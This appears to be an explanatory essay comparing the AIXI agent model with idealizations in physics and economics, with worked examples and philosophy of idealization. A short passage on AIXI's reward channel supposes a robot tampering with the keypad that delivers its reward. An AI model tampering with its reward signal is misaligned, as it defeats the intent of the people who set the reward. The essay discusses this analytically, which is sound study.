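# AIXI compared with idealizations in economics and physics

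## What AIXI and the four comparison models assume

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown world and acts in it to maximize the reward it expects. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, because it has unlimited computing power and treats every world that a computer program could generate as possible. Physics and economics have also long relied on models that nobody can build or find in the real world. These include the frictionless plane and the ideal gas in physics, and homo economicus (a model person who always chooses the best available option) and perfect competition (a model market in which no buyer or seller can affect the price) in economics.

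Each of the five is an idealization, meaning a deliberately false simplifying assumption or a model built on such assumptions. None of them is true of any real thing. Engineers still calculate with the ideal gas law even though real molecules take up space, and refusing to use it for that reason would usually waste time. Falsehood alone is therefore little reason to reject a model. Whether a false model is useful or misleading, AIXI included, depends on exactly what it assumes and what its makers wanted it for.

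### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes AIXI as an agent that takes turns with an environment. In each cycle, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move. The environment is everything that receives the agent's actions and sends something back, so in chess it includes the board, the opponent and whoever assigns the rewards.

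If the agent knew how its environment worked, it could compare every possible course of behavior over its lifetime and choose the one with the highest total reward. Hutter says this is unremarkable because the unrealistic assumption of a known environment makes the problem trivial. AIXI is meant for the case where the agent does not know how its environment works.

AIXI's hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. *The AIXI Architecture*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the agent to a scientist who pokes at a black box and tries to guess the program inside. The agent discards any program whose output doesn't match what it has seen. Infinitely many programs always remain that fit everything so far but make different predictions, so the agent needs some way to trust a few of them more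 than the rest.

AIXI gives a program that is ℓ bits long the weight 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The rule comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, explains it with coin flips. If a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, is fed fair coin flips in place of a program, the chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2 to the power −ℓ. The Solomonoff prior of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. A million ones in a row have a high prior because a short program prints them, while a typical random string of the same length has a minute one because even its shortest program has to spell it out bit by bit. The prior also depends on the choice of machine, which affects program lengths.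 Hutter presents the scheme as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Occam's preference for the simplest. Environments with real randomness need no special treatment, since each is a mixture of deterministic ones.

The remaining ingredient is planning. The value of an action now depends on what the agent will do next, which depends on what it will have seen by then. AIXI therefore works through the whole tree of possible futures up to a final cycle m, its horizon. At its own turns it takes the best action, and at the environment's turns it takes an average. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts all of this in one line:

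$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal Turing machine, q is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions a₁ to a_m, would print exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to o_m r_m. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle k to the horizon m. Each "max" picks the best action at that point, each Σ in front of the bracket averages over the observations and rewards the environment might return, and "arg max" returns the best action instead of its score. Maximizing and averaging alternate because the agent will see each observation and reward before it acts again.

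AIXI needs no separate term for learning, because the condition under the last sum fixes the past actions, observations and rewards and so excludes any program that contradicts them. The weights do not add up to one, but this does not affect the choice of action, because normalizing them would divide every score by the same number. Someone must still choose the horizon m, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* identifies as the only significant choice left open.

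AIXI's equation is not computable, meaning that no program can evaluate it and finish with the answer. The last sum runs over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general procedure can identify which ones. Hutter describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could output guesses that eventually settle on the right action without ever signalling that they have settled. Later results suggest that exact AIXI may be harder to compute than that.

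### A case with three programs

A case small enough to do by hand shows the parts working together. The world is a machine with two buttons, A and B. The agent will press twice, and it sees nothing except the payout. Only three programs are in the running:

- Always-A (2 bits, weight 1/4): button A pays 1 every time and B pays nothing.
- Always-B (3 bits, weight 1/8): button B pays 1 every time and A pays nothing.
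- Late-A (5 bits, weight 1/32): the first press pays nothing. On the second press A pays 3 and B pays nothing.

In thirty-seconds, the weights of Always-A, Always-B and Late-A are 8, 4 and 1. If the agent presses A first and Always-A is true, it receives 1, learns that Always-A is true, presses A again and ends with 2, which adds 8 × 2 = 16 to the score. If either of the others is true, it receives nothing and must then choose between Always-B and Late-A. Pressing B is worth 4 × 1 = 4 and pressing A is worth 1 × 3 = 3, so it presses B, which adds 4. The total score for starting with A is 20.

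Suppose instead that the agent presses B first. If Always-B is true, it collects 1 twice, which adds 8 to the score. Otherwise it receives nothing, Always-B is ruled out, and its best second press is A, which adds 8 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 11. Starting with B therefore scores 8 + 11 = 19, less than starting with A, so the agent presses A.

If the payout is zero, that observation eliminates Always-A, which had the largest weight. The remaining weights, rescaled to add up to one, are 4/5 for Always-B and 1/5 for Late-A. Pressing B now has an expected reward of 0.8 and pressing A has 0.6, so the agent switches to B.

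An agent that looked only one press ahead would have preferred A by 8 to 4. Over two presses the lead shrinks to 20 to 19, because even a press that earns nothing provides information, and AIXI counts the value of that information without a separate instruction to explore. The choice also depends on the size of the prizes as well as their probabilities. If the prize under Late-A had been above 4, an agent that had pressed A and earned nothing would have pressed it again, on a hypothesis with a one-in-five chance of being true.

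### Four assumptions behind AIXI

Unlimited computation is the most conspicuous assumption. In a world with two actions and two possible responses, a plan for ten cycles has to cover more than a million histories, and by 140 cycles the number exceeds the usual estimates for atoms in the observable universe. There are also infinitely many programs to consider. Hutter states the assumption openly at the start of the 2003 paper and argues that it does not trivialize the subject. Unlimited computation makes perfect chess easy but not driving a car, because nobody has written down precisely what the problem of driving a car is. The assumption separates the question of which action is right from how to calculate it in time.

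AIXI is also separate from its environment. In Hutter's construction, the agent and the environment are two machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot read or alter. They are connected only by the tapes that carry actions one way and perceptions the other. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from body, and mention a common comparison with a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player. A real computer is made of the same matter as its surroundings, which can heat it, cut off its power or change its memory. Hutter did not invent this separation for AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats it as the typical assumption of reinforcement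 learning, the branch of AI in which a single agent learns from rewards.

AIXI receives its reward through a fixed channel. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the model, the environment writes both the observation and the reward on its output tape. Hutter chose this design because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate what counts as good. But in a robot the reward has to come from something physical, perhaps a battery gauge or a teacher with a keypad, and the robot may be able to interfere with it. The formula contains only the number r_k, so it does not distinguish a reward that the teacher meant to give from one that the agent obtained by tampering with the keypad.

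Unlike the others, the assumption of a computable world may be true. AIXI requires only that some computable probability distribution generates what the agent sees. This is a weak assumption by the standards of machine learning, where theorists often also assume that the rules stay the same over time or that the present state contains all the relevant history. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, then AIXI's hypotheses cover every physically possible environment. They call that conjecture widely accepted and name the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter, since he has proposed that consciousness may depend on incomputable physics. The assumption fails in a world that contains a second AIXI, because AIXI is itself incomputable.

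### The four comparison models

The frictionless plane is a tilted surface on which a body slides without friction or air resistance. Its acceleration is g sin θ, whatever the body's weight, where g is the acceleration of free fall and θ is the angle of the slope. The model isolates what gravity contributes to motion. Galileo worked with slopes in the early seventeenth century because free fall was too quick for his clocks. Applying the same reasoning to a level plane leads to the idea that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight observed that mechanics is in this sense built on perpetual motion at every stage, and that nobody objects to this. Physicists assume a smoothness and a rigidity that no real object has, and Knight argued that their laws work in practice because they know how to allow for what they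 left out.

The ideal gas consists of molecules that have no size, exert no forces on one another except when they collide, and lose no energy in collisions. These assumptions imply PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, T is absolute temperature and R is a constant. Physicists wanted a single law to cover the regularities that experimenters had found one at a time in thin gases, and an explanation of those regularities in terms of moving molecules. A real gas follows the law more closely as its density falls, because the size of its molecules and the forces between them matter less. A measurable quantity that determines how far a real system departs from an idealization is called a control parameter. Density is the control parameter for the ideal gas, and friction is the one for the frictionless plane.

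*Homo economicus* refers to two different figures, and people often apply arguments about one to the other. The narrow figure is a self-interested agent who seeks to maximize his own utility. *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces him to John Stuart Mill, who meant him for a limited purpose. In *On the Definition of Political Economy* (1836), Mill restricts political economy to the production and distribution of wealth, so far as these depend on the laws of human nature, rather than the whole of human nature or of human conduct in society.

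The broad figure has consistent preferences, and they can be preferences for anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard conditions in 1944. The person can rank any two gambles, and the ranking never runs in a circle. For any gamble that falls between a better one and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. And if the person prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not reverse the preference. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing

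$$V(P)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

where P is a gamble, p_i is the probability of outcome x_i, and u(x_i) is a number for how much the person values it. Someone who gives everything away can satisfy all of this as easily as a miser. Evidence of generosity therefore counts against the narrow figure and leaves the broad one untouched, while evidence that preferences run in circles counts against the broad one. In its full strength the model adds complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve whatever optimization problem results. Economists built it to derive demand and prices from individual choices. It is also a close relative of AIXI: when Hutter traces AIXI's ancestry, one of the two lines is the theory of sequential decisions that von Neumann and the mathematician Richard Bellman began.

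Perfect competition places such people in a market. Knight complained that economists had assumed it for generations without saying what it required, so he listed its assumptions. Everyone acts with complete rationality, by which Knight meant that they pursue ordinary human motives deliberately and with full knowledge of the consequences. Goods, effort and everything else that enters a calculation can be divided without limit. Moving, exchanging and communicating cost nothing. Every buyer knows every seller's offers, and nobody colludes or holds a monopoly. Knight called these assumptions "idealizations or purifications of tendencies which hold good more or less in reality". He distinguished them from assumptions that he made for convenience and that were flatly contrary to fact, such as that society has no productive property that anyone could sell or lease. He used the "drastic assumptions"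 to show the forces of competition at work without disturbance, and also to explain profit, which he defined as a return beyond what the resources used are worth. There is no profit under perfect competition, but real businesses make profits, and Knight argued that the cause is uncertainty, which the model leaves out.

| Model | What it sets to zero or infinity | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Frictionless plane | Friction and air resistance: zero | Describe the part of a motion that is due to gravity |
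| Ideal gas | Size of molecules and forces between them: zero | Describe how pressure, volume and temperature are related in thin gases |
| Homo economicus | Inconsistency and the cost of deciding: zero. Foresight: unlimited | Describe choices in markets; set a standard for consistent choice |
| Perfect competition | Each trader's influence on price and the cost of moving, trading and communicating: zero. Divisibility of goods: infinite | Describe the tendencies of markets, as a first approximation |
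| AIXI | The environment's power to alter the agent: zero. Computing power: infinite | Set a standard for general agents; bound what any agent can achieve |

### Describing, setting a norm and bounding

The last column of the table mixes three uses, and different evidence bears on each. A model that describes real systems is an approximation, an inexact description whose error can in principle be stated. It fails when the error is too large for its purpose. Knight thought that economics needed vastly greater corrections than mechanics, and that economists had been careless about making them. People who build on a theory forget that its assumptions were unreal, adopt its principles whole, and base policy on them. Knight wrote that policies "must fail, and fail disastrously" when they rest on perpetual-motion reasoning that nobody has recognized as such.

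A normative ideal is a model of how an agent should reason or act. People's departures from it do not refute it, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses arithmetic to distinguish a standard from advice, since Peano's axioms determine which sums are correct but are no guide to teaching children to add. Hutter intended AIXI partly as a norm, a gold standard at which practical programs should aim. But a limited agent may do badly by imitating a norm for an unlimited one. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Standard decision theory requires that person to act on everything that follows from what they know, and so to work out the digit, even when the calculation takes more effort than the prize is worth. Savage suspected that any theory that accounted for the effort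 of thinking would run into paradox, though he could not prove it.

The third use is to bound what is possible. A bound can be useful even if nothing can reach it. It is wrong if something exceeds it, and useless if everything real falls so far below it that it rules nothing out. Genewein and colleagues mainly use AIXI this way, treating it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI bounds expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. It maximizes this average by construction, so how much the bound matters depends on whether one cares about that average.

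AIXI can do terribly in any single environment. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives a pair of worlds in which the first action leads permanently to either heaven, with a reward of 1 in every cycle, or hell, with a reward of 0. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other. No agent can succeed in both without being told which world it is in. Whatever AIXI does first, it ends up in hell in one of the worlds, where an agent built for that world would have collected the full reward. Genewein and colleagues likewise accept that a specialized algorithm may outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark, and expect AIXI to overtake it only as the set of tasks grows broader.

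## Philosophers on when a false model can be trusted

An engineer who sizes a tank with the ideal gas law draws conclusions about a real gas from a model of one that does not exist. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what justifies this. Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), reviewed thirty years of the debate and found little sign of agreement. But each of the main accounts identifies a different way a false model can go wrong, and AIXI and the four older idealizations compared with it are not all vulnerable to the same ones.

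### Putting the complications back

The usual starting point is Ernan McMullin's 1985 paper *Galilean Idealization*. McMullin wanted to know how Galileo simplified things and whether simplifying got in the way of truth. *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi 2022) quotes his main distinction, between causal and construct idealization. In causal idealization, scientists simplify the physical situation itself, as Galileo did when he rolled hard balls down smooth slopes so that gravity acted almost alone. In construct idealization, they simplify the description, work out the simple case, and then gradually add the complications back. They have reason to trust the model if its predictions improve along the way.

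The ideal gas fits this account well. In the nineteenth century Johannes van der Waals replaced PV = nRT with

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT$$

where b allows for the space that molecules take up and a for the attraction between them. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law again. Nobody can change a or b for a given gas, but each enters the equation together with the density n/V. The correction to the pressure is a(n/V)², and the molecules take up a fraction b(n/V) of the container. Both shrink as the gas gets thinner, so the longer equation explains why the shorter one works and where it will stop working. Van der Waals's equation is itself false. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, point out that it still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres and that its numbers are often off, though it does predict that a gas can turn into a liquid, which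 the ideal gas law does not.

McMullin required corrections to come from the picture behind the model, in this case molecules that have a size and attract one another, because almost any equation will fit the data with enough extra terms. If the picture keeps leading to corrections that work, he argued, it must resemble the real structure of the thing being modeled. Bakshi calls this reasoning "a cheap way out", which it would be if the successful corrections were the only evidence for that structure. For gases, physicists can also compare the molecular size that b implies with estimates from quite different experiments.

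### Leaving something out for good

Scientists do not always mean to restore what they leave out. Weisberg reserved the name "Galilean" for simplifications that make a calculation manageable until someone can do better. Minimalist idealization includes only the causes that make a difference to what is being explained, and it omits the rest permanently because more detail would not improve the explanation. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several conflicting models because no single one serves every purpose. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that each of these practices needs its own justification. Economists have long kept several models of a market. According to Knuuttila and Morgan's *Deidealization* (2019), by the end of the nineteenth century they already had different supply-and-demand diagrams for race horses, which few people buy or sell, and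 for fish, which spoil.

Whether the frictionless plane is Galilean or minimalist depends on the question. Ordinary sliding friction is proportional to the force that presses the body against the slope, so putting it back changes the acceleration from g sin θ to

$$g(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta)$$

where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a 30-degree ramp with μ = 0.3, a crate accelerates at about 0.24g, while the frictionless formula gives 0.5g. Anyone who wants to know when the crate will reach the bottom has to put friction back. But someone who wants to know whether a heavy crate slides faster than a light one can leave it out for good, because weight appears in neither formula. Air resistance is different. It does not grow with weight, so it slows a light crate more than a heavy one of the same shape.

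A minimalist therefore has to show that the omitted factor makes no difference. Collin Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the usual test, which is to remove the false assumption, or replace it with a true one, and see whether the predictions change much. Rice doubts that many models have assumptions separable enough to test one at a time.

### What an unrealistic assumption is meant to assert

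Milton Friedman started economists' version of this argument in 1953, when he defended unrealistic assumptions on the ground that only predictions matter. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), the philosopher Alan Musgrave argued that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption that the same sentence can express: negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions.

The assumption that "no seller can affect the price", from the model of perfect competition, can be read in three ways. As a negligibility assumption, it means that each seller's effect on the price is too small to matter, which is plausible for a wheat farmer but false for the only airline on a route. As a domain assumption, it means that the theory applies only to markets where no seller can affect the price. This makes the theory hard to refute, but it may apply to very little. As a heuristic assumption, it means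 that the economist will work out the simple case first and drop the assumption later, so the result doesn't describe any real market until then.

Musgrave suspected that economists change what an assumption means when it is criticized. In his account, they first use it to claim that some factor is negligible. When critics show that the factor matters, they treat the assumption as a limit on where the theory applies. When that limit turns out to exclude most of the world, they treat the assumption as only a first step. Because the wording stays the same, nobody notices how much weaker the theory's claims have become.

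Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, uses the example of a closed economy. Almost no country has one, but Mäki argues that economists who assume a closed economy often mean that foreign trade has effects too small to matter for their purpose. Whether this is true depends on both the economy and the purpose. Trade may be negligible for someone forecasting inflation to the accuracy policymakers usually expect, but not for someone who needs a finer forecast.

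Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, adds assumptions that economists make because they could not otherwise solve the problem at all. One of his cases shows that assuming perfect competition for this reason can have drawbacks. In 1957 Robert Solow proposed measuring productivity growth as the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital do not explain. The calculation needs each input's share of costs, valued at marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). Statistical agencies do not normally record marginal cost, but under perfect competition it equals the price, so Solow could use shares of income, which agencies do record.

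Productivity measured in this way rose in booms and fell in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall argued that the method was at least partly responsible. Suppose that firms charge 20 percent more than marginal cost and labor receives 60 percent of income. Labor's correct weight is then 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. If labor grows 5 percentage points faster than capital, it adds 3.6 points to the growth of output per unit of capital, but Solow's formula uses a weight of 0.6 and so attributes only 3 points to labor. It wrongly counts the other 0.6 points as productivity growth. Firms hire in booms and lay people off in recessions, so the error follows the business cycle. Roeger later compared Solow's measure with one based on costs and prices. In theory the two should have agreed, but they did not, and allowing for prices above marginal cost explained more than 90 percent of the difference. Economists had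 assumed for convenience that prices equal marginal cost, and only by relaxing that assumption did they find that it had helped to create the pattern they were trying to explain.

Musgrave's categories also apply to AIXI's assumption of unlimited computing power, if someone offers AIXI as a description of real machines. It cannot be a negligibility assumption, because limits on computing shape the design of every real program. If it were a domain assumption, the theory would apply to no real agents. That leaves a heuristic assumption, which is close to how Hutter presents it, and in that case no one can draw conclusions about real machines until the assumption has been relaxed.

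### When the end of the series is the wrong object

Relaxing an assumption by degrees produces a series, such as ever thinner gases or ever smoother slopes, that ends in the ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, the philosopher Ronald Laymon proposed as a condition for using the ideal that a system's behavior must get closer to the ideal's behavior as the system gets closer to the ideal. Some series fail this condition in ways that are easy to miss.

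Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses the word "idealization" more narrowly than most writers do. For him it means a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties describe the system of interest inexactly. The inexact description by itself is only an approximation. A body of unit mass falling from rest through thin air has the speed

$$v(t)=gt-\frac{gkt^2}{2}+\cdots$$

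where k measures the resistance of the air. Keeping only the first term gives an approximation. Introducing an imaginary body that falls in a vacuum, where v = gt exactly, gives an idealization. For short falls it does not matter which of the two one uses. Norton shows with simple geometry that it can matter a great deal.

A sphere of radius 1 can be stretched into a capsule, a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end. If the cylindrical part has length a, the capsule's surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2 as a grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has the ratio 2, and it is a good stand-in for a very long capsule. If the sphere instead grows equally in all directions, the ratio is 3/r, where r is the radius, and it approaches 0. But no infinite sphere has that ratio, because every point on its surface would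 have to be infinitely far from its center.

Finally, the sphere can be stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, shaped like a rugby ball. Its volume is 4πa/3, where a is half its length, and its surface area approaches π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Yet the shape at the end of the series is again the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The ratios differ because the ellipsoid tapers and the cylinder does not. However long the ellipsoid gets, its radius averaged along its length is π/4, and the average of the squared radius is 2/3. For a long thin shape, the ratio is twice the first average divided by the second, which gives 3π/4 for the ellipsoid. For the cylinder, both averages are 1, so the ratio is 2.

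The limit property is 3π/4, the value the ratio approaches along the series, and it describes a very long ellipsoid almost perfectly. The limit system is the cylinder, the object at the end of the series. Its ratio is about 15 percent too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further does not remove this error.

A level frictionless plane has the same problem for some questions. A body that starts at 1 meter per second stops after about 10 seconds if μ is 0.01 and after about 100 seconds if μ is 0.001. As friction falls toward zero, the body's speed after 5 seconds approaches 1 meter per second, which is its speed on the ideal plane. But its final speed is 0 on any real plane, however smooth, and 1 meter per second on the ideal one. The model is therefore reliable over any fixed period, if friction is low enough, but wrong about what happens in the end. Many theorems about learning agents, including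 AIXI, concern what happens in the end.

Even the ideal gas is strange if taken literally. Norton examines a limit in which the number of molecules grows without bound while their diameter shrinks to zero. The way two colliding spheres bounce depends on where their surfaces touch, but points have no surfaces. A collision between points leaves six unknown velocity components and only four equations, three from the conservation of momentum and one from the conservation of energy, so the laws of motion no longer determine the result. PV = nRT still holds as an approximation because it does not depend on the outcome of any particular collision.

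Physicists who study boiling and freezing often treat the number of molecules as infinite, because only then do their equations give a perfectly sharp transition. Some philosophers have concluded that science needs such infinite systems. Norton disagrees, partly because infinite systems can break laws that every finite system obeys. In an example from the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford, infinitely many spheres sit at rest until a disturbance arrives "from infinity" and sets nearly all of them moving, which violates the conservation of energy. Physicists add conditions to exclude such cases, and they choose those conditions using their knowledge of how finite systems behave.

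Norton also argues that the sharp edge doesn't require the infinite system. The curve (x/L)²ⁿ is smooth for every finite n, but at n = 100 it is below one billionth at x = 0.9L and above one hundred million at x = 1.1L, which for most purposes is a vertical wall. He adds that if real substances had perfectly sharp transitions, that would refute the theory that they consist of finitely many atoms. Philosophers still disagree about these limits, but Norton seems right on the narrower point that a limit property can be trustworthy when the limit system is not.

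### The dispute over de-idealization

De-idealization means checking a model by removing or relaxing some of its false assumptions. Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that scientists often do not try to do this. In the passages that Luo and Chua quote, she holds that some idealizations are permanent because nobody is trying to remove them, and that researchers put little effort into controlling their influence.

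Knuuttila and Morgan doubt that scientists could simply reverse an idealization. Economists usually start with something simple rather than removing details from a full picture of a market, so there is no fuller picture to go back to. The omitted factors may be too many to list, and they may interact, so factors that are negligible one by one may matter together. Some assumptions are also needed for the mathematics to work. What economists do is often closer to building something new than to restoring details that earlier economists removed. To get from "utility" to the quality-adjusted life years that health services use, they had to decide what makes a year of life better or worse, set death at 0 and full health at 1, and survey patients.

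Homo economicus is these philosophers' hardest case. Knight later remarked that perfect knowledge and foresight had made his version of this model person a slot machine, with no intelligence at all. The obvious correction is to make the person uncertain about the future, which would require him to think, and Knuuttila and Morgan observe that building reasoning into the model is a considerable problem in artificial intelligence. AIXI is one attempt at that problem, though it ignores the time and computation that reasoning takes.

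Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism but argue that the critics have the wrong kind of check in mind, one that would lead all the way back to a complete description of the world, which no science has. A scientist can still show that a false model is close, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic, even if that is partly false too. What counts as close depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing, but useless for studying facial expressions.

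To check whether a model's results depend on its false assumptions, scientists can vary a parameter within one family of models, such as a or b in van der Waals's equation. Where there is no such parameter, they can compare models of different kinds. The first exact descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where general relativity breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the symmetry caused the singularities, but they had no practical way of relaxing it gradually. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used different mathematics, without assuming the symmetry, and proved that singularities arise under quite general conditions.

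The third procedure is to refine the model repeatedly and compare its predictions with measurements. Newton's theory of gravity at first seemed to account for only half the rate at which the Moon's elongated orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one step further, and the discrepancy disappeared. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom matched a measured constant of hydrogen to three figures, but other discrepancies remained after every refinement, and physicists gave the model up.

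Another of Luo and Chua's examples is weaker. The Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, gained acceptance in the 1960s as a description of fluids near the temperature and pressure at which liquid and gas become indistinguishable. One important exponent was measured at about 4.2. Older theories predicted 3, and a 1964 Ising model calculation gave 5.20. Reducing the error from 1.2 to 1.0 is little reason to trust a model, so the example depends mainly on the closer agreement that came later.

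The two sides also draw on different sciences. Luo and Chua take their examples from physics, where a false assumption often sets a quantity to zero. Knuuttila and Morgan take theirs from economics, where some assumptions, such as perfect foresight, are not numerical. But other economic assumptions are easier to relax. Peruzzi (2022), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, examines the Bertrand model, in which a few firms compete by setting prices, and finds two later models that replace some of its assumptions with more realistic ones. This suggests that de-idealization is sometimes possible in both sciences and has to be judged assumption by assumption.

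### Ideals of reasoning

AIXI and the broad version of homo economicus also serve as standards for how to choose. Homo economicus, for instance, never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A person with those preferences might pay a penny to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B, and end up with the original item and three pennies less. That is a bad result however many people choose this way, so a survey of how people choose cannot refute the standard, though other things can.

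Mark Colyvan argued in *Idealisations in Normative Models* (2013) that many so-called norms of rationality are simplifications that theorists adopted for convenience, much as physicists treat a fluid as incompressible. The requirement to know everything that follows from one's beliefs is a good candidate, since Savage's bettor does not seem irrational for failing to work out a remote digit of pi in time. If the requirement is only a convenience, it needs the same kind of justification as any other false assumption. The same goes for AIXI's unlimited computing power, since nobody thinks a program ought to have infinite memory.

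An ideal may also be a poor guide for agents who can only get closer to it. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied this for degrees of belief in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017). They showed that, for suitable ways of measuring accuracy and incoherence, some ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's beliefs more accurate. For example, someone might be 60 percent confident that it will rain and 60 percent confident that it will not. If a truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Lowering both figures to 55 percent reduces the total to 0.505, and lowering both to 50 percent, which is fully coherent, reduces it to 0.5.

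Moving closer to the ideal does not always help, however. If the same person moves to 90 percent for rain and 10 percent against, the beliefs are again fully coherent, but on a dry day the total error is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, about three times what it was at the start. Anyone who recommends an ideal to imperfect agents therefore has to show which steps toward it help. Economists have a more discouraging result of this kind, the theorem of the second best, by which meeting one more condition of an ideal can make things worse if another remains unmet.

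An ideal may also be irrelevant to comparing the available options. The Philosophers' Magazine's *reconsidering idealisation* recounts Amartya Sen's argument that people can judge which of two feasible arrangements is more just without knowing what perfect justice is. Similarly, a researcher can test which of two learning programs earns more reward on a set of tasks without referring to AIXI. Finally, an ideal may set the wrong standard for what is good. If an agent that met the standard perfectly would do something plainly unreasonable, that counts against the standard, even if few or no agents could ever meet it.

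### Four questions for the evidence

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any of the five models.

1. Is there a control parameter? Friction and density are easy to measure and to change. The number of traders is an obvious candidate for perfect competition, and computing time for AIXI. It is much harder to think of one for the wall between AIXI and its environment, because it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to be slightly separate from the world.

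2. Does the error shrink with the parameter? Having a parameter is not enough, as the ellipsoid shows. The answer can also differ between two properties of the same system, so one has to ask about the particular property that the conclusion concerns.

3. Does the conclusion survive when someone relaxes the assumption? This question makes sense even without a parameter, because one can compare models of different kinds. The philosopher John Earman put the principle strictly: an effect that disappears when the idealizations go was never a real effect.

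4. Is the omitted feature what the question is about? A closed-economy model might forecast inflation well enough and still be useless for predicting the effect of a tariff. Perfect competition might likewise predict prices well and still, if Knight was right, be unable to explain profit. AIXI's separation from its environment does no harm if the question is how to play chess. It matters a great deal if the question is whether a machine would tamper with its own reward.

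## Physics and economics results that measure the error of an ideal

We can sometimes calculate in advance how wrong an ideal will be, and under what conditions. For a block on a slope, the calculation takes a few lines of algebra.

### A sliding block

Gravity pulls a block of mass m straight down with a force mg. On a slope of angle θ, the component mg sin θ acts down the slope and the component mg cos θ presses the block against it. The slope pushes back with an equal force, and sliding friction acts uphill with μ times that force. By Newton's second law, ma = mg sin θ − μmg cos θ. Dividing by m gives the formula with friction used earlier, a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

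The frictionless formula, g sin θ, is therefore too high by the fraction

$$\frac{g\sin\theta-a}{a}=\frac{\mu}{\tan\theta-\mu}$$

On a 30-degree slope with μ = 0.01, the block accelerates at 0.491g instead of the 0.5g that the frictionless formula predicts, an error of 1.8 percent. With μ = 0.1, the error is 21 percent. If μ stays at 0.01 and the slope flattens to 5 degrees, the error rises to 13 percent, and at 1 degree the formula gives more than twice the true acceleration. The control parameter is therefore the ratio of μ to tan θ, so reducing friction while flattening the slope could make the model less accurate.

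Anyone with a ruler and a stopwatch can measure μ. Suppose a block slides 0.8 meters from rest in 0.6 seconds on a 40-degree slope. Its acceleration is 4.4 meters per second squared, which gives μ ≈ 0.25. For the same block and surface at 30 degrees, the corrected formula then predicts 2.8 meters per second squared, while the frictionless formula predicts 4.9. Measuring the acceleration at 30 degrees tests the correction because the measurement at 40 degrees has already fixed μ.

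All of this assumes the block is already sliding. Friction on a block at rest instead matches whatever force acts along the slope, up to a maximum of μₛ mg cos θ, where μₛ is the static coefficient. The block stays put until tan θ exceeds μₛ. The steepest angle at which it stays put is the angle of repose, as defined in a laboratory guide from the University of Mississippi. With μₛ = 0.6 that angle is 31 degrees, so the block does not move on a 30-degree slope.

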